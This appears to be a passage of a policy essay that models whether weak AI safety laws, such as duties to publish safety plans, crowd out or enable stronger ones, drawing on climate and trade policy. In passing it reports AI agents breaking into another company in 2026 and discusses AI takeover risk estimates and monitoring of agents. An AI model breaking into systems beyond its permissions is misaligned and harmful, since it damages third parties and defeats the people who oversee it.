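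With a budget of 10 units and both of the running example's measures available, the employees would choose the strong one. It uses 8 units and removes 1.25 points of risk per unit, compared with about 0.67 for the weak one. In such a company, a weak measure displaces a strong one only if the employees misjudge the two or have to choose too early. For instance, they might win the weak measure in January, leaving 7 units, and then learn in June that engineers have found a way to build a reliable shutdown mechanism for 8. So employees who expect better techniques soon have a reason to keep part of the budget in reserve.

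The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will try to satisfy them, which may do little to reduce the risk. Shlegeris gives the example of outside risk assessors who have to justify their conclusions to an important audience. They will concentrate on the problems they can explain to that audience, and the company will do the same.

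Laws are further complicated because legislators must choose safeguards in advance, favor those that outsiders can verify, and contend with lobbyists who rewrite the text. Redwood Research argues that under these conditions, a developer no longer has a general budget that it will spend on whatever works best. Whether it adopts a safeguard depends partly on cost, but perhaps more on how easy the demand is to understand and which groups happen to like it.

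This weakens the fixed-appetite argument against weak laws, because that argument assumes that the 3 units of appetite a legislature saves by rejecting a publication duty would remain available for a shutdown power. They may not. If people support publication because they distrust secretive companies, their support does not transfer to a shutdown power when the publication bill fails. A shutdown power well within society's appetite for safety might still fail because few voters understood it.

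Even without a general budget for safety, a weak measure can still crowd out a stronger one. If a company or legislature acts mainly to relieve outside pressure, a weak measure that reduces the pressure also reduces the reason to do more. A measure that costs a company half a unit and calms most of the public may then do more to prevent a strong law than a 3-unit measure that nobody notices. To predict the damage, a critic would need to know how satisfied people will be with the weak measure, which can't be reliably inferred from the cost of complying with it.

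## The view that appetite for safety can grow

A weak safety law can make a stronger one easier to pass if it changes what officials know, who supports them, or how much money or effort the next step takes. The 7 units of appetite that remain after a 3-unit publication law might then grow to 8, or even 12, by the time a shutdown bill comes to a vote.

Much of the research on this possibility concerns climate policy. Many economists favor carbon pricing, which makes companies pay for the greenhouse gases they emit through a tax or tradable permits. Governments have mostly started with other policies, such as efficiency standards or subsidies for solar power, and some advocates worry that these crowd out carbon pricing. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) explores the opposite hypothesis, that early policies can remove the obstacles to a strict carbon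 price, a process researchers call policy sequencing. The obstacles include high costs, organized opposition, agencies that lack expertise, and the fear that other countries will not make the same effort.

### How a weak law could enlarge the appetite

A government needs people who understand the subject to enforce a demanding law, and they can learn by working on a modest one. Germany founded its environment ministry after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, mainly to deal with nuclear safety. The ministry had little experience of energy policy until 1991, when it took charge of a law supporting renewable electricity. According to Pahle and colleagues, its staff drew on that experience to design the law's successor, the renewable energy act of 2000.

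An AI publication law could have a similar effect. Officials who had read twenty companies' safety plans would know which promises an outsider can check, and perhaps which companies could halt their systems if ordered to. Legislators would then have less reason to doubt that an agency could use a shutdown power competently. But this requires someone in government to read the plans and have some influence on later policy. Germany's emissions trading authority grew to about 160 staff, yet it mainly handled administration and did little to shape later policy. A law that only makes companies post documents on their own websites might build no expertise within government.

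Companies that profit from a law also have a reason to defend it. Germany's 2000 act directed money to equipment makers and new investors outside the traditional power companies, which had resisted change. In California, renewable energy companies and electric utilities came to support the state's climate policies and helped defeat a 2010 ballot measure that would have effectively repealed its greenhouse gas rules. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls the hoped-for result a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. In such a spiral, a growing clean energy industry supports stricter climate policy, which makes the industry grow further.

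The most likely AI counterparts are companies that sell audits, security tests or insurance. Even a modest audit requirement could bring them a lot of business, whereas a duty to publish plans brings them little. People who value a weak law mainly for what it might lead to should therefore regret that California's SB 53 lost its audit clause more than the clause's direct effect on risk would justify.

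However, these supporters may not want the strong measure. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy industry opposes replacing its support with stricter carbon pricing. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner find the California and European sequence politically effective but warn that it can overpay favored companies and lock in poor policies. An auditor whose income depends on new AI systems might likewise oppose a halt. Creating a new industry also doesn't necessarily weaken the old one. In *What About Emissions?*, Peng reports that subsidies in a model of the US energy system expanded clean technology but left oil and gas use high in many areas.

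Costs can also fall. Solar power in Germany needed support of around 500 euros per megawatt-hour in 2000, and the government created a protected market partly to reduce that figure. Prices then fell steeply, though global markets came to drive most of the decline. As renewables became cheaper, governments raised their targets. California raised its target for renewable electricity from 20 percent to 33 percent, and in 2015 to 50 percent by 2030. *Laying Green Groundwork* (Driscoll 2025) argues that making alternatives available before taxing carbon is especially important in the United States, where economic growth depends heavily on consumer spending. People object less to a carbon tax once they can buy alternatives to the things it makes more expensive.

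A rapid expansion can also reduce support. The surcharge on German electricity bills that paid for renewables rose from 35.9 to 52.7 euros per megawatt-hour between 2012 and 2013, provoking substantial public criticism. The government responded by redesigning the subsidies. It also exempted more than 2,100 companies from at least part of the surcharge, which probably kept heavy industry from blocking the policy. An early law that costs more than its sponsors expected may need similar changes before it can lead to stricter measures.

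Common rules may also increase the appetite for safety because a company will sometimes accept a burden only if its rivals bear it too. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed as more companies enter the race. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, the others slow down too, and all of them can be better off.

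In the model, some companies also keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Such companies could support a rule that slowed everyone, even though they would refuse to slow down alone.

A publication duty relieves little of this pressure, since companies can meet it without slowing down. It could help indirectly if publishing a promise to delay dangerous releases gave rivals a reason to believe it. The effect would also depend on the rule covering all serious competitors, including foreign ones. One government can sometimes start this process alone. Federal law lets California request permission to set stricter vehicle emission standards, which other states can then adopt. Repeated rounds of this have tightened the national standards.

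### Adding growth to the budget model

Let g be the growth in society's appetite for safety that the weak measure causes. If the legislature passes the weak measure, the appetite left for a strong one is B − w + g. The weak measure therefore crowds out a strong measure of cost s only if B − w + g < s ≤ B. The band of threatened measures narrows from w units to w − g and disappears when g reaches w.

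In the running example, B is 10 and w is 3.

| Growth caused by the weak measure | Appetite left for a strong measure | Strong measures crowded out | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 7 units | Those costing more than 7 and up to 10 | The 8-unit measure is lost |
| 1 unit | 8 units | Those costing more than 8 and up to 10 | The 8-unit measure can pass |
| 3 units | 10 units | None | No further change |
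| 5 units | 12 units | None | The 12-unit measure can pass |

If appetite grows by 1 unit, the legislature can pass the 8-unit measure as well as the weak one, removing 12 points of risk instead of 2. If it grows by 5 units, the legislature can pass a 12-unit measure that could not have passed without the weak one. If experience with the publication law reduces the appetite needed to pass a shutdown power by 1 unit, that makes as much room for the shutdown power as 1 unit of growth.

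Growth in appetite supports this view only if the weak measure causes it. Suppose instead that a news story adds 1 unit to society's appetite whether or not the legislature has passed the publication law. The 8-unit measure can now pass after the publication law, because 8 units remain. But without that law, the legislature could have passed a measure needing up to 11 units, so measures needing between 8 and 11 are now at risk. This range is one unit higher than before, but just as wide. Rising public concern about AI is therefore not enough to show that weak laws are harmless. Showing that requires an argument that the laws themselves contributed to the concern or reduced the appetite needed for the next law.

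Growth is negative if the publication law makes people complacent, and the band of threatened measures then becomes wider than w.

### Incidents and near misses

An accident can increase the appetite for safety faster than any agency or industry could. Germany created its environment ministry in response to the Chernobyl accident, and the ministry was still shaping energy policy decades later. But people can respond only to accidents they hear about, and an AI company whose system misbehaves in an internal test has little reason to disclose it.

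A weak law that requires companies to report incidents could therefore increase the appetite for a strong one. Suppose that AI companies have ten minor incidents a year, that the public normally hears about one, and that each public incident adds 0.5 units of appetite. If a reporting rule means the public hears about six, appetite grows by 3 units instead of 0.5. The extra 2.5 units offset most of the 3 that the weak measure uses. The real effect would probably be smaller, since the sixth report may alarm people less than the first.

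A safeguard that prevents minor incidents could instead reduce society's appetite for safety, by removing an occasion for stricter rules. This worry became more pressing in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach gave AI companies a stronger commercial reason to invest in safety and made governments more aware of the danger. By September, some people concerned with AI safety were asking whether work that prevented such warnings did much lasting good.

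They treat safety as having an equilibrium level, to which it tends to return after a disturbance. An AI company invests in safety until further spending no longer pays, so if a charity funds similar work, the company can spend less. Governments and the public also react to visible failures. When failures become rarer, concern and pressure for safeguards fade. Preventing a minor failure may then do little to reduce risk in the long run, because the failure would have prompted somebody to act.

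The argument doesn't apply to safety work that barely changes the number of visible failures, such as research on how countries could verify a treaty or ambitious research on making far more capable systems safe. The argument also stops applying once AI systems are able to take over from humans, because inadequate safety could then lead directly to a takeover, with no earlier warning to learn from. Nobody knows when that point will come, so developers who put off strong controls to preserve useful warnings could easily wait too long. Small early incidents might also lead companies to prevent larger ones, in which case neglecting safety would bring fewer dramatic incidents than the argument predicts.

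The running example illustrates when this loss would outweigh a safeguard's benefits. The weak measure removes 2 points of risk. Suppose it also prevents an accident that had a 10 percent chance of happening and would have made the 10-point strong measure 30 percentage points more likely to pass. Preventing the accident gives up 0.1 × 0.3 × 10, or 0.3 points, of expected risk reduction, much less than the 2 points gained. If the accident had a 60 percent chance of happening and would make the strong measure 50 percentage points more likely to pass, the expected loss would be 3 points and the safeguard would do net harm. This comparison leaves out the damage the accident itself would do.

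This objection barely applies to a publication duty, because such a duty is unlikely to prevent many accidents. It applies much more to effective partial safeguards, such as monitoring that catches an AI agent before it breaks into another company's computers.

### What more political will might be worth

Greenblatt tentatively estimated the risk of an AI takeover for the scenarios in his ranking of safety strategies by political will. He put it at about 45 percent if a small team works inside a company whose leadership hardly cares about safety, and about 7 percent if there is a strong international agreement and a slowdown. He has since said that he expects a considerably smaller reduction. In his more recent estimates, which use somewhat different definitions of the scenarios, the risk under an agreement is nearer 19 percent.

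These are one researcher's judgments about events with no precedent. Greenblatt also stresses that the benefit depends on how well governments carry out the agreement and how focused their political will is. The smaller reduction, 26 percentage points, is still far larger than anything in the running example. If a weak law made the world 1 percentage point more likely to move from the low-will scenario to the international agreement, it would reduce the risk of takeover by about a quarter of a point, and if it made the move 1 point less likely, it would increase the risk by the same amount. For a law with small direct benefits, these indirect effects could decide whether it is worth passing. But Greenblatt's estimates compare very different levels of political will, and they don't indicate whether a publication law would shift political will from one to the other.

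### Strong laws that follow weak ones

*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) provides the broadest evidence for policy sequencing. It covers the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and sorts climate policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations and carbon pricing. Fifteen of the countries had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. In twelve of those, carbon pricing tended to come after all seven other types.

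Linsenmeier and colleagues also measured the breadth of each country's climate policies by counting how many of the eight types it had used in each of six sectors, for a maximum of 48. Countries introducing a carbon price scored 29.5 on average, about 11 points higher than randomly chosen countries that had no carbon price at the time. Countries with broader policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, although this result was less robust when the researchers left out individual countries.

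Sequencing would produce this pattern, but so could other things. Countries whose voters care about the climate may pass both subsidies and carbon prices, even if the subsidies have no effect on whether the carbon prices pass. An invented example shows how misleading the pattern could be. In 100 states voters worry about AI, and in another 100 they don't. Of the worried states, 80 pass a weak law. Later, 40 percent of the worried states pass a strong law, and the rate is the same whether or not they passed the weak one. Of the unworried states, 20 pass a weak law and 5 percent later pass a strong one, again at the same rate with or without the weak law.

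Of the 100 states with a weak law, 33 go on to pass a strong one, compared with 12 of the 100 without. The weak law appears to almost triple the chance of a strong law, though it had no effect in any state. Even if the weak law had done harm, cutting every state's chance of passing a strong one by a fifth, about 26 of the states with a weak law would still pass a strong one, more than twice as many as in the other group.

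Linsenmeier and colleagues found signs of such a common cause. When they accounted for other differences between countries, such as income and fossil fuel reserves, the link between broad climate policies and carbon pricing became smaller and less statistically significant. They concluded that at least part of the link came from characteristics that influence both, and they don't claim that the rest is necessarily causal. Causation could also run the other way, since a government that already plans a carbon price may introduce subsidies to prepare for it.

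The choice of countries also limits the evidence. The finding that carbon pricing comes last covers only countries that eventually adopted it, so it doesn't show how often early policies aren't followed by carbon pricing. Several large emitters without a carbon price had already used as many kinds of policy as the adopters had, and they may have been about to adopt one or may have stopped. The study also left out some pioneers of carbon pricing, including Norway, Sweden and Finland, because the data on their other policies were incomplete. Those countries might have shown whether a government can adopt the strong measure early. Five of the fifteen adopters were European countries that joined the same emissions trading system, so their adoptions were closer to one decision than to five independent ones.

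Tracing how one law led to another can provide better evidence than counting laws. Pahle and colleagues say a convincing case must identify an obstacle, explain how the earlier policy helped remove it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. California's 2010 ballot fight meets part of this test, because earlier policies had helped create the companies that defended the state's rules. Germany is harder to interpret. The government elected in 1998 already planned to expand renewable energy, and in 2002 the environment minister took over responsibility for renewables from the more skeptical economics ministry. The earlier law had given the environment ministry useful experience, but the election also helps explain both the expansion and the transfer of responsibility.

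Even where a weak law does help a strong one, it may take too long. Linsenmeier and colleagues found that the average gap between a country's other climate policies and its carbon price ranged from about 5 years in the EU countries to about 18 in Canada. In Peng's modeling, if the United States relied on subsidies for ten years before introducing a carbon price, the price in 2050 would have to be 11 percent higher than if it had started with one, for the same total emissions. After twenty years of subsidies, it could have to be 40 percent higher, or 67 percent if the subsidies had also been unreliable. A government that delays climate policy can at least try to catch up with a higher carbon price, but if an AI catastrophe came before the strong law did, it might be impossible to make up for the delay.

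Legislators can shorten the wait by putting the next step into the first law. *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, a release from the German climate research institute PIK, recommended linking the closure of some coal plants to higher carbon prices in the following decade. For AI, a publication law could set a date on which outside audits begin, so that opponents would have to repeal the audits instead of just blocking a new bill. The delay would give both opponents and auditors time to organize.

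## How each assumption changes the decision

A legislator voting on a publication law doesn't know how large society's appetite for safety is or how the law will change it, but two estimates are enough to decide. Let p be the chance that the strong measure passes if the legislature rejects the weak one, and q the chance that it passes if the legislature adopts the weak one. People who think appetite is fixed expect q to be lower than p, while those who think it can grow expect q to be close to p or higher.

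### The rule

In the running example, the weak measure removes 2 points of risk and the strong one removes 10. We assume that a strong measure passed later replaces the weak one, so the total reduction is 10 points, not 12.

- Refusing the weak measure yields 10 points with probability p and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 10p.
- Adopting it yields 10 points with probability q and 2 points otherwise, so it is worth 10q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 8q.

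Averaging this way is reasonable because the points are probabilities. A 30 percent chance of removing 10 points lowers the overall probability of a catastrophe by 3 points.

The legislature should adopt the weak measure if 2 + 8q is greater than 10p. If the weak measure removes v points and the strong one V, the condition for adopting becomes:

v(1 − q) > V(p − q)

The left side is the protection that the weak measure gives in cases where no strong one follows. The right side is the expected loss from crowd-out, which is 10(p − q) in the example. Since q can't be negative, this loss is at most 10p, and there is none when p is zero. A strong measure with a 5 percent chance of passing is not strictly unattainable, but the expected loss from crowding it out is at most half a point. Attainability is therefore a matter of degree, and the less attainable the strong measure is, the less harm a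 weak one can do by crowding it out.

The legislature should adopt the weak measure when p is below a certain limit, which depends on how adoption affects the strong measure's chances. If adoption rules out the strong measure, q is zero and the limit is 0.2. If adoption halves the chance, the limit rises to one third. If adoption leaves the chance unchanged or raises it, the legislature should adopt the weak measure regardless of p.

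| Chance of the strong measure after a refusal (p) | Value of refusing | Adopting, if that rules out the strong measure | Adopting, if that halves its chance | Adopting, if that leaves its chance unchanged | Lowest q that justifies adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Any |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | Any |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

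In the rows for 0 and 0.1, people who disagree completely about society's appetite for safety should still vote the same way. Their disagreement should affect their votes only if the strong measure has a fair chance of passing.

A weak measure can also make a stronger one less likely and still be worth adopting. In the earlier example of 100 legislatures, the weak law cut the strong law's chance from 20 percent to 15 percent. That lowers expected protection by half a point, but the weak law adds 1.7 points through the cases where no strong law follows.

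Salib defended New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 bill on catastrophic AI risks, and could have done so while conceding much to the critics. With the figures used here, the bill would have been worth passing even if it had eliminated any chance of a stronger one, as long as that chance had been below 20 percent.

### What follows a refusal

The rule assumes that a legislature ends up with nothing if it refuses the weak measure and fails to pass the strong one. This assumption is often too pessimistic. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the legislature passed a publication law the next year.

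Suppose the legislature could always return to the weak measure if the strong one failed. Refusing the weak measure would then be worth 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, and adopting it would be better only if q were higher than p, so any crowd-out would be a reason to wait. If the weak measure were still available half the time after the strong one failed, refusing would be worth 1 + 9p, and a weak measure that ruled out the strong one would be worth adopting only when p was below about 0.11.

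Critics of weak laws could rely on this point much more than they do. Its strength depends on how long the legislature would have to wait for another bill and how good that bill would be. Salib was pessimistic about both. He noted that the Trump administration opposed AI safety rules and had four years left, and that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. He also thought the average AI bill was "horrible", so a legislature that rejected a careful bill might well get a worse one.

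### From appetite to probabilities

The budget model can supply values for p and q. Suppose society's appetite for safety is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15 units. The 8-unit strong measure can pass alone if appetite is at least 8, so p is 0.7. Once the weak measure has used 3 units, the strong one can pass only if appetite is at least 11, so q is 0.4. Refusing the weak measure is worth 7 points and adopting it is worth 5.2, so the legislature should refuse.

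If adopting the weak measure also makes appetite grow by 3 units, q rises to 0.7. Adopting is then worth 7.6 points and becomes the better choice. For the 8-unit measure, any growth above 2.25 units is enough.

| Cost of the strong measure | p | q if appetite is fixed | Value of refusing | Value of adopting, appetite fixed | Value of adopting, growth of 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
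| 8 units | 0.7 | 0.4 | 7 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| 12 units | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4.4 |

When appetite was known to be exactly 10 units, the weak measure did harm only if the strong one required 8. When appetite is fixed but its size is unknown, the weak measure does harm whichever of the three amounts the strong one requires. In each case, there is a 3 in 10 chance that the weak measure uses up units the strong one needed. That is an expected loss of 3 points, and the weak measure removes only 2.

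So uncertainty about the size of a fixed appetite can strengthen the case against weak laws, but how much depends on the range. If appetite could be anywhere from 5 to 35 units, the chance would fall to 1 in 10 and the expected loss to 1 point.

### Why adoption might change the odds

The budget model assumes that laws use up willingness. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, reach a similar result without a budget. In their model, a law stays in force until another replaces it. One politician proposes changes and a second can veto them. The second accepts any proposal she likes at least as much as the existing law. Both may lose their positions before the next round.

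A modest reform can then get in the way of a larger one. In a made-up example, AI law is scored by its strictness, and the existing law is at −1. The legislator with the deciding vote wants the law at 0, so she will accept anything up to 1, which is no further from 0 than the existing law. A reformer who wants very strict rules can therefore move the law to 1 today.

Suppose an election then gives the deciding vote to someone who wants the law at 2. If the law is still at −1, it is 3 away from what she wants, so she will accept anything up to 5. If it is already at 1, it is only 1 away, so she will go no further than 3. By taking today's reform, the reformer has lost the chance of a law at 5, and q for that law is zero.

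Other election results change the advice. If the deciding vote goes to someone who wants laxer rules while the reformer still controls the agenda, neither will accept the other's proposals and the law will stay where it is, so the reformer does better to have moved it to 1 beforehand. But if opponents of regulation win both the agenda and the deciding vote, the early reform can backfire, because a legislator who strongly dislikes the existing law will accept a more drastic reversal. Buisseret and Bernhardt conclude that a reformer has reason to hold back when those in power after the election are likely to agree with each other, whether for or against regulation, and to act now when they are likely to be deadlocked.

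Much of this depends on the proposer making take-it-or-leave-it offers. If the legislator who wanted the law at 2 could amend the bill, she would set it at 2 whatever the starting point, and the reformer would gain nothing by waiting.

Politicians and campaigners sometimes reason this way. In 1969 the British Labour government tried to limit the powers of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of Parliament. Michael Foot and other Labour members who wanted to abolish it helped defeat the plan, and Foot worried that reform would give the Lords more legitimacy and a longer life. Forty years later, a coalition called TheClean.org opposed a US climate bill because the public might take its passage to mean "that the problem is solved".

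Both arguments were about q, and both could have been correct about q but relied on too high an estimate of p. Parliament took another thirty years to remove most hereditary members from the House of Lords and has never abolished the chamber. The climate bill failed, and Congress has not passed a stronger version. Two outcomes aren't enough to establish the odds, but they are what we would expect if p had been low.

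Opponents of reform can use the same logic. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite a historian's view that the Second Reform Act of 1867, in which a Conservative government gave more working-class men the vote, postponed further reform for nearly twenty years. When people who dislike regulation propose a weak AI bill, that is some evidence that they expect it to make a stronger one less likely. They may be mistaken, or may prefer the weak bill to an uncertain future.

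Economists have had a similar argument about trade, where the weak measure is a deal between a few countries and the strong one is global free trade. *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements* (Levy 1997) presents a model in which a two-country deal can give influential groups more than global free trade would, so those groups block the wider agreement. In this model, the deal can never increase support for global free trade, so q is at most p. *Regionalism and Multilateralism* (Krishna 1998) finds that a partial deal can make a politically feasible global agreement infeasible, in which case q is zero.

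Ornelas (2008), in *Feasible multilateralism and the effects of regionalism*, concludes more hopefully that regional deals can leave the world better off, because countries that lower tariffs on each other's goods tend to lower them for outsiders as well. In his model, politically motivated governments would never agree to complete free trade, so regional deals don't make it any less likely.

The three models make different assumptions about who gains from a partial deal and how governments respond, and none was built for safety law. They show that q can be well below p for reasons unrelated to public fatigue or complacency. But the size of the gap for a given AI bill has to be estimated with evidence from experiments and past regulation.

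### Delay

A weak measure may delay the strong one without making it less likely. To see how much delay is tolerable, we can treat the 2 and the 10 as the yearly benefits of the two measures and add them up over ten years. The totals are scores for comparing the options and are no longer probabilities.

Suppose the strong measure would take effect three years from now if the legislature refused the weak one. It would then provide 10 a year for seven years, a total of 70. If the legislature adopts the weak measure at once, and this delays the strong one by d years, the total has two parts:

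- The weak measure provides 2 a year until the strong one replaces it, which comes to 2(3 + d).
- The strong measure provides 10 a year for the time that remains, which comes to 10(7 − d).

With the weak measure, the total is 76 − 8d, where d is the number of years it delays the strong one. This is more than 70, the total without the weak measure, only if the delay is less than 0.75 years, or nine months. A one-year delay gives 68, which is slightly worse than 70, and a three-year delay gives 52.

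With these benefits, the longest tolerable delay is always a quarter of the time people would have waited for the strong measure anyway. That is three months if the strong law was one year away, and eighteen months if it was six years away. Legislatures that meet once a year can seldom delay a bill by just a few months, so if a weak law delays an imminent strong one at all, it will probably do more harm than good.

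The calculation also assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which few people who worry about advanced AI believe. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027*, gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research. That would be about two years after a vote at the end of 2026. If the benefit of both measures doubled then, the tolerable delay would shrink from nine months to six, because a late strong law would be missing in the years when it mattered most.

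The conclusion would be the opposite if no law could do any good after 2028. A strong law due at the end of 2029 would then come too late, so the weak one would be worth adopting however long it delayed the strong one. Short timelines therefore support a weak law if the strong one would miss the dangerous period anyway, but count against it if the strong one would arrive just in time.

### Which estimates matter most

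The decision is most sensitive to the gap between p and q. Overestimating both by 0.1 changes the comparison between adopting and refusing by only 0.2 points. If only p is wrong by 0.1, the comparison changes by a full point, which is half the weak measure's value. People who argue about how likely a strong law is may therefore be focusing on the less important number, unless that likelihood is so low that the gap must be small.

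The decision also depends on the relative strength of the two measures, especially when the weak one does very little. Suppose a publication law removes only 0.2 points, the strong measure removes 10, and p is 0.2. The publication law is then worth adopting only if q stays above about 0.18. A drop of 2 percentage points in the strong law's chances would cancel the publication law's benefit, and nobody can measure a political effect that small. If the publication law removed the original 2 points, q could fall to zero before the two options were equal.

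An agreement between the United States and China is a less artificial test. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's team has proposed a verified deal to slow AI development and put the chance of it or something similar at 5 to 20 percent. That estimate doesn't assume that legislatures refuse weaker laws, so it is only a rough substitute for p. Suppose such a deal would remove 30 points of risk, the invented figure used earlier for a worldwide halt, and a weak law would remove 2.

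| Chance of the deal if the legislature refuses the weak law | Chance below which adopting the weak law does net harm |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | None |
| 10 percent | About 4 percent |
| 20 percent | About 14 percent |

At the bottom of the range, the weak law is worth adopting even if it ends any chance of a deal. In the middle, the law would do net harm only if it eliminated more than half of that chance, which is hard to believe of a state law on publishing safety plans. At the top, lowering the chance of a deal by 6 percentage points would be enough to do net harm. Kokotajlo recommends smaller steps such as chip tracking and whistleblower protections, and thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He evidently expects these steps to make a deal more likely.

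A legislator only needs to know which side of the threshold each value falls on, not the exact value. Doctors use the same method when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets out two probabilities of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the higher one. A test is worth its risks only when the probability falls between the two, because only then could the result change the decision.

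Suppose a legislator believes that the weak law would rule out the strong one, and that p is somewhere between 0 and 0.15. Learning p more precisely wouldn't change the decision, because the weak law is the better choice throughout that range. But if p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the best choice without more information is to refuse the weak law, which is worth 3 points on average. A legislator who learned the true value before voting could adopt the weak law in the first case and refuse it in the second, for an average of 3.5. The extra half point is a quarter of what the weak law would provide, and a sponsor might gain much of it by counting votes.

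## What counts as attainable, and who decides

A sponsor can count votes to judge whether a strong law could pass this year. To be attainable, the law must also be technically workable, stay in force and take effect in time to help.

### What engineers can do

Suppose a law required AI companies to protect their models' weights from the most capable thieves, such as the intelligence services of large countries. Weights are the numbers that store what a model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The law would be valuable because it would keep rivals from catching up by theft, but no company today can be confident of keeping out a determined government.

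Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, concludes in *The Closing Window* that nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted a model. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Companies train a model on many chips at once and save copies along the way, so there are many places to steal it from. Even if a company kept tamper-proof records of every copy, an attacker might recover the weights from physical traces of the hardware's activity (a side-channel attack). This would be easier for the company's own staff than for an outsider. If a law ordered companies to delete dangerous models, inspectors therefore could not confirm that they had obeyed.

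Legislators can still pass a rule that nobody can meet. If regulators enforce it strictly, no company can lawfully train a powerful model, so the security rule becomes a ban and attracts as much opposition as one. If regulators grant waivers, the strong law does little more than a weak one. A deadline several years away gives companies a reason to develop what they lack, but then the law's value depends on whether their research succeeds. If it has an even chance of succeeding by the deadline, and regulators would drop the rule if it failed, a 10-point measure has an expected value of 5 points, before accounting for the chance that legislators reject it.

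Crude measures are often easier to build than precise ones. Under an agreement to stop training dangerous models, governments would ideally monitor AI chips closely enough to tell training apart from ordinary use. Barnett reports that the tools for this need to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. Governments could instead switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, which engineers already know how to do. But everybody would then lose the use of existing AI systems too, so society would need a much greater appetite for safety to accept this cruder measure.

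Whether a rule is attainable also depends on what it targets. Training one of the most advanced models may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. Officials can find a data center with 100,000 chips, but they have little hope of finding every small cluster that could run a stolen copy. A legislator who hears that a strong law is technically impossible should therefore ask whether the goal is impossible or only the bill's method.

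### Feasibility as a limit and as a chance

Political obstacles are seldom as firm as technical ones. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith (2012) separate two senses of "feasible" in *Political Feasibility*. In the yes-or-no sense, an outcome is infeasible if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature. In the other sense, feasibility comes in degrees. Economic conditions, institutions and culture make an outcome more or less likely to be achieved, and people can change all three over time.

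"Congress will never pass that" is usually a claim about chances, even though it is phrased as a yes-or-no claim, because legislators could vote for a shutdown power. An advocate who treats it as a hard limit will give up on measures that have a 10 or 20 percent chance of passing, and the earlier calculations showed that a 20 percent chance can be enough to change the decision.

In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (2007), Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood propose that an action is feasible for someone who would have a reasonable chance of succeeding if they tried. A person with no medical training might successfully remove an appendix by extraordinary luck, but the operation still isn't feasible for them. It is feasible for a surgeon, including one who has retired and will never operate again.

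This test is useful for safety laws because it separates bills that failed from bills that nobody pushed. But applying it requires deciding whose attempt counts. Almost every law is feasible if "trying" means that a majority votes yes, but hardly any are if it means that one member introduces a bill. A sensible standard lies between the two, perhaps a sponsor on the right committee, a workable text and a year of organized support.

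The answer also depends on who is asking. The probability p that the strong law passes if the legislature refuses the weak one is the chance that somebody makes a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that anyone will make an attempt, and an attempt would succeed half the time. For an ordinary member with no influence over the agenda, p is 0.1. Refusing the weak law is worth 1 point to that member and adopting it is worth 2, even if adoption rules out the strong law.

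The committee chair can make sure the attempt happens. If she will, p is 0.5 and refusing is worth 5 points. She and the ordinary member can agree about how everyone else in the chamber will vote and still both be right to vote differently from each other on the weak law.

### Professor Procrastinate

The chair might refuse the weak law and then never get around to the strong one. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) discussed a case of this kind in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to do it and has the time, so it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, even though he could. If he declines, the editor will find another reviewer, who will do an adequate job.

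In the running example, accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 2, and accepting without writing is worth 0. Should he accept?

Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, say he should not accept. Actualists judge an option by what would in fact happen if the person took it. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action available to him. They think it doesn't matter that he would fail to follow through, since following through is up to him.

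Possibilists complain that actualism lets people use their own faults as an excuse. A committee chair could defend a weak law by saying that she would never have found time for a better one, even though she sets the calendar. Jackson and Pargetter reply that the professor ought to accept and write the review, and is at fault for being someone who won't. But it doesn't follow that he ought to accept, when accepting would leave the editor with nothing. Similarly, a chair who accepts the weak law because she knows her own habits may be choosing correctly and still deserve criticism for those habits.

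The trouble with possibilism is that following its advice can harm other people. If the chair refuses the weak law and then neglects the strong one, the public gets no protection. The philosopher Douglas Portmore has defended an intermediate position, on which something counts as one of a person's options if she could secure it by forming the right intentions now. The chair could apply this test by fixing a hearing date and publishing a draft before she votes down the weak bill. The strong law counts as one of her options if these steps would lead her to see it through, but not if she would abandon it anyway.

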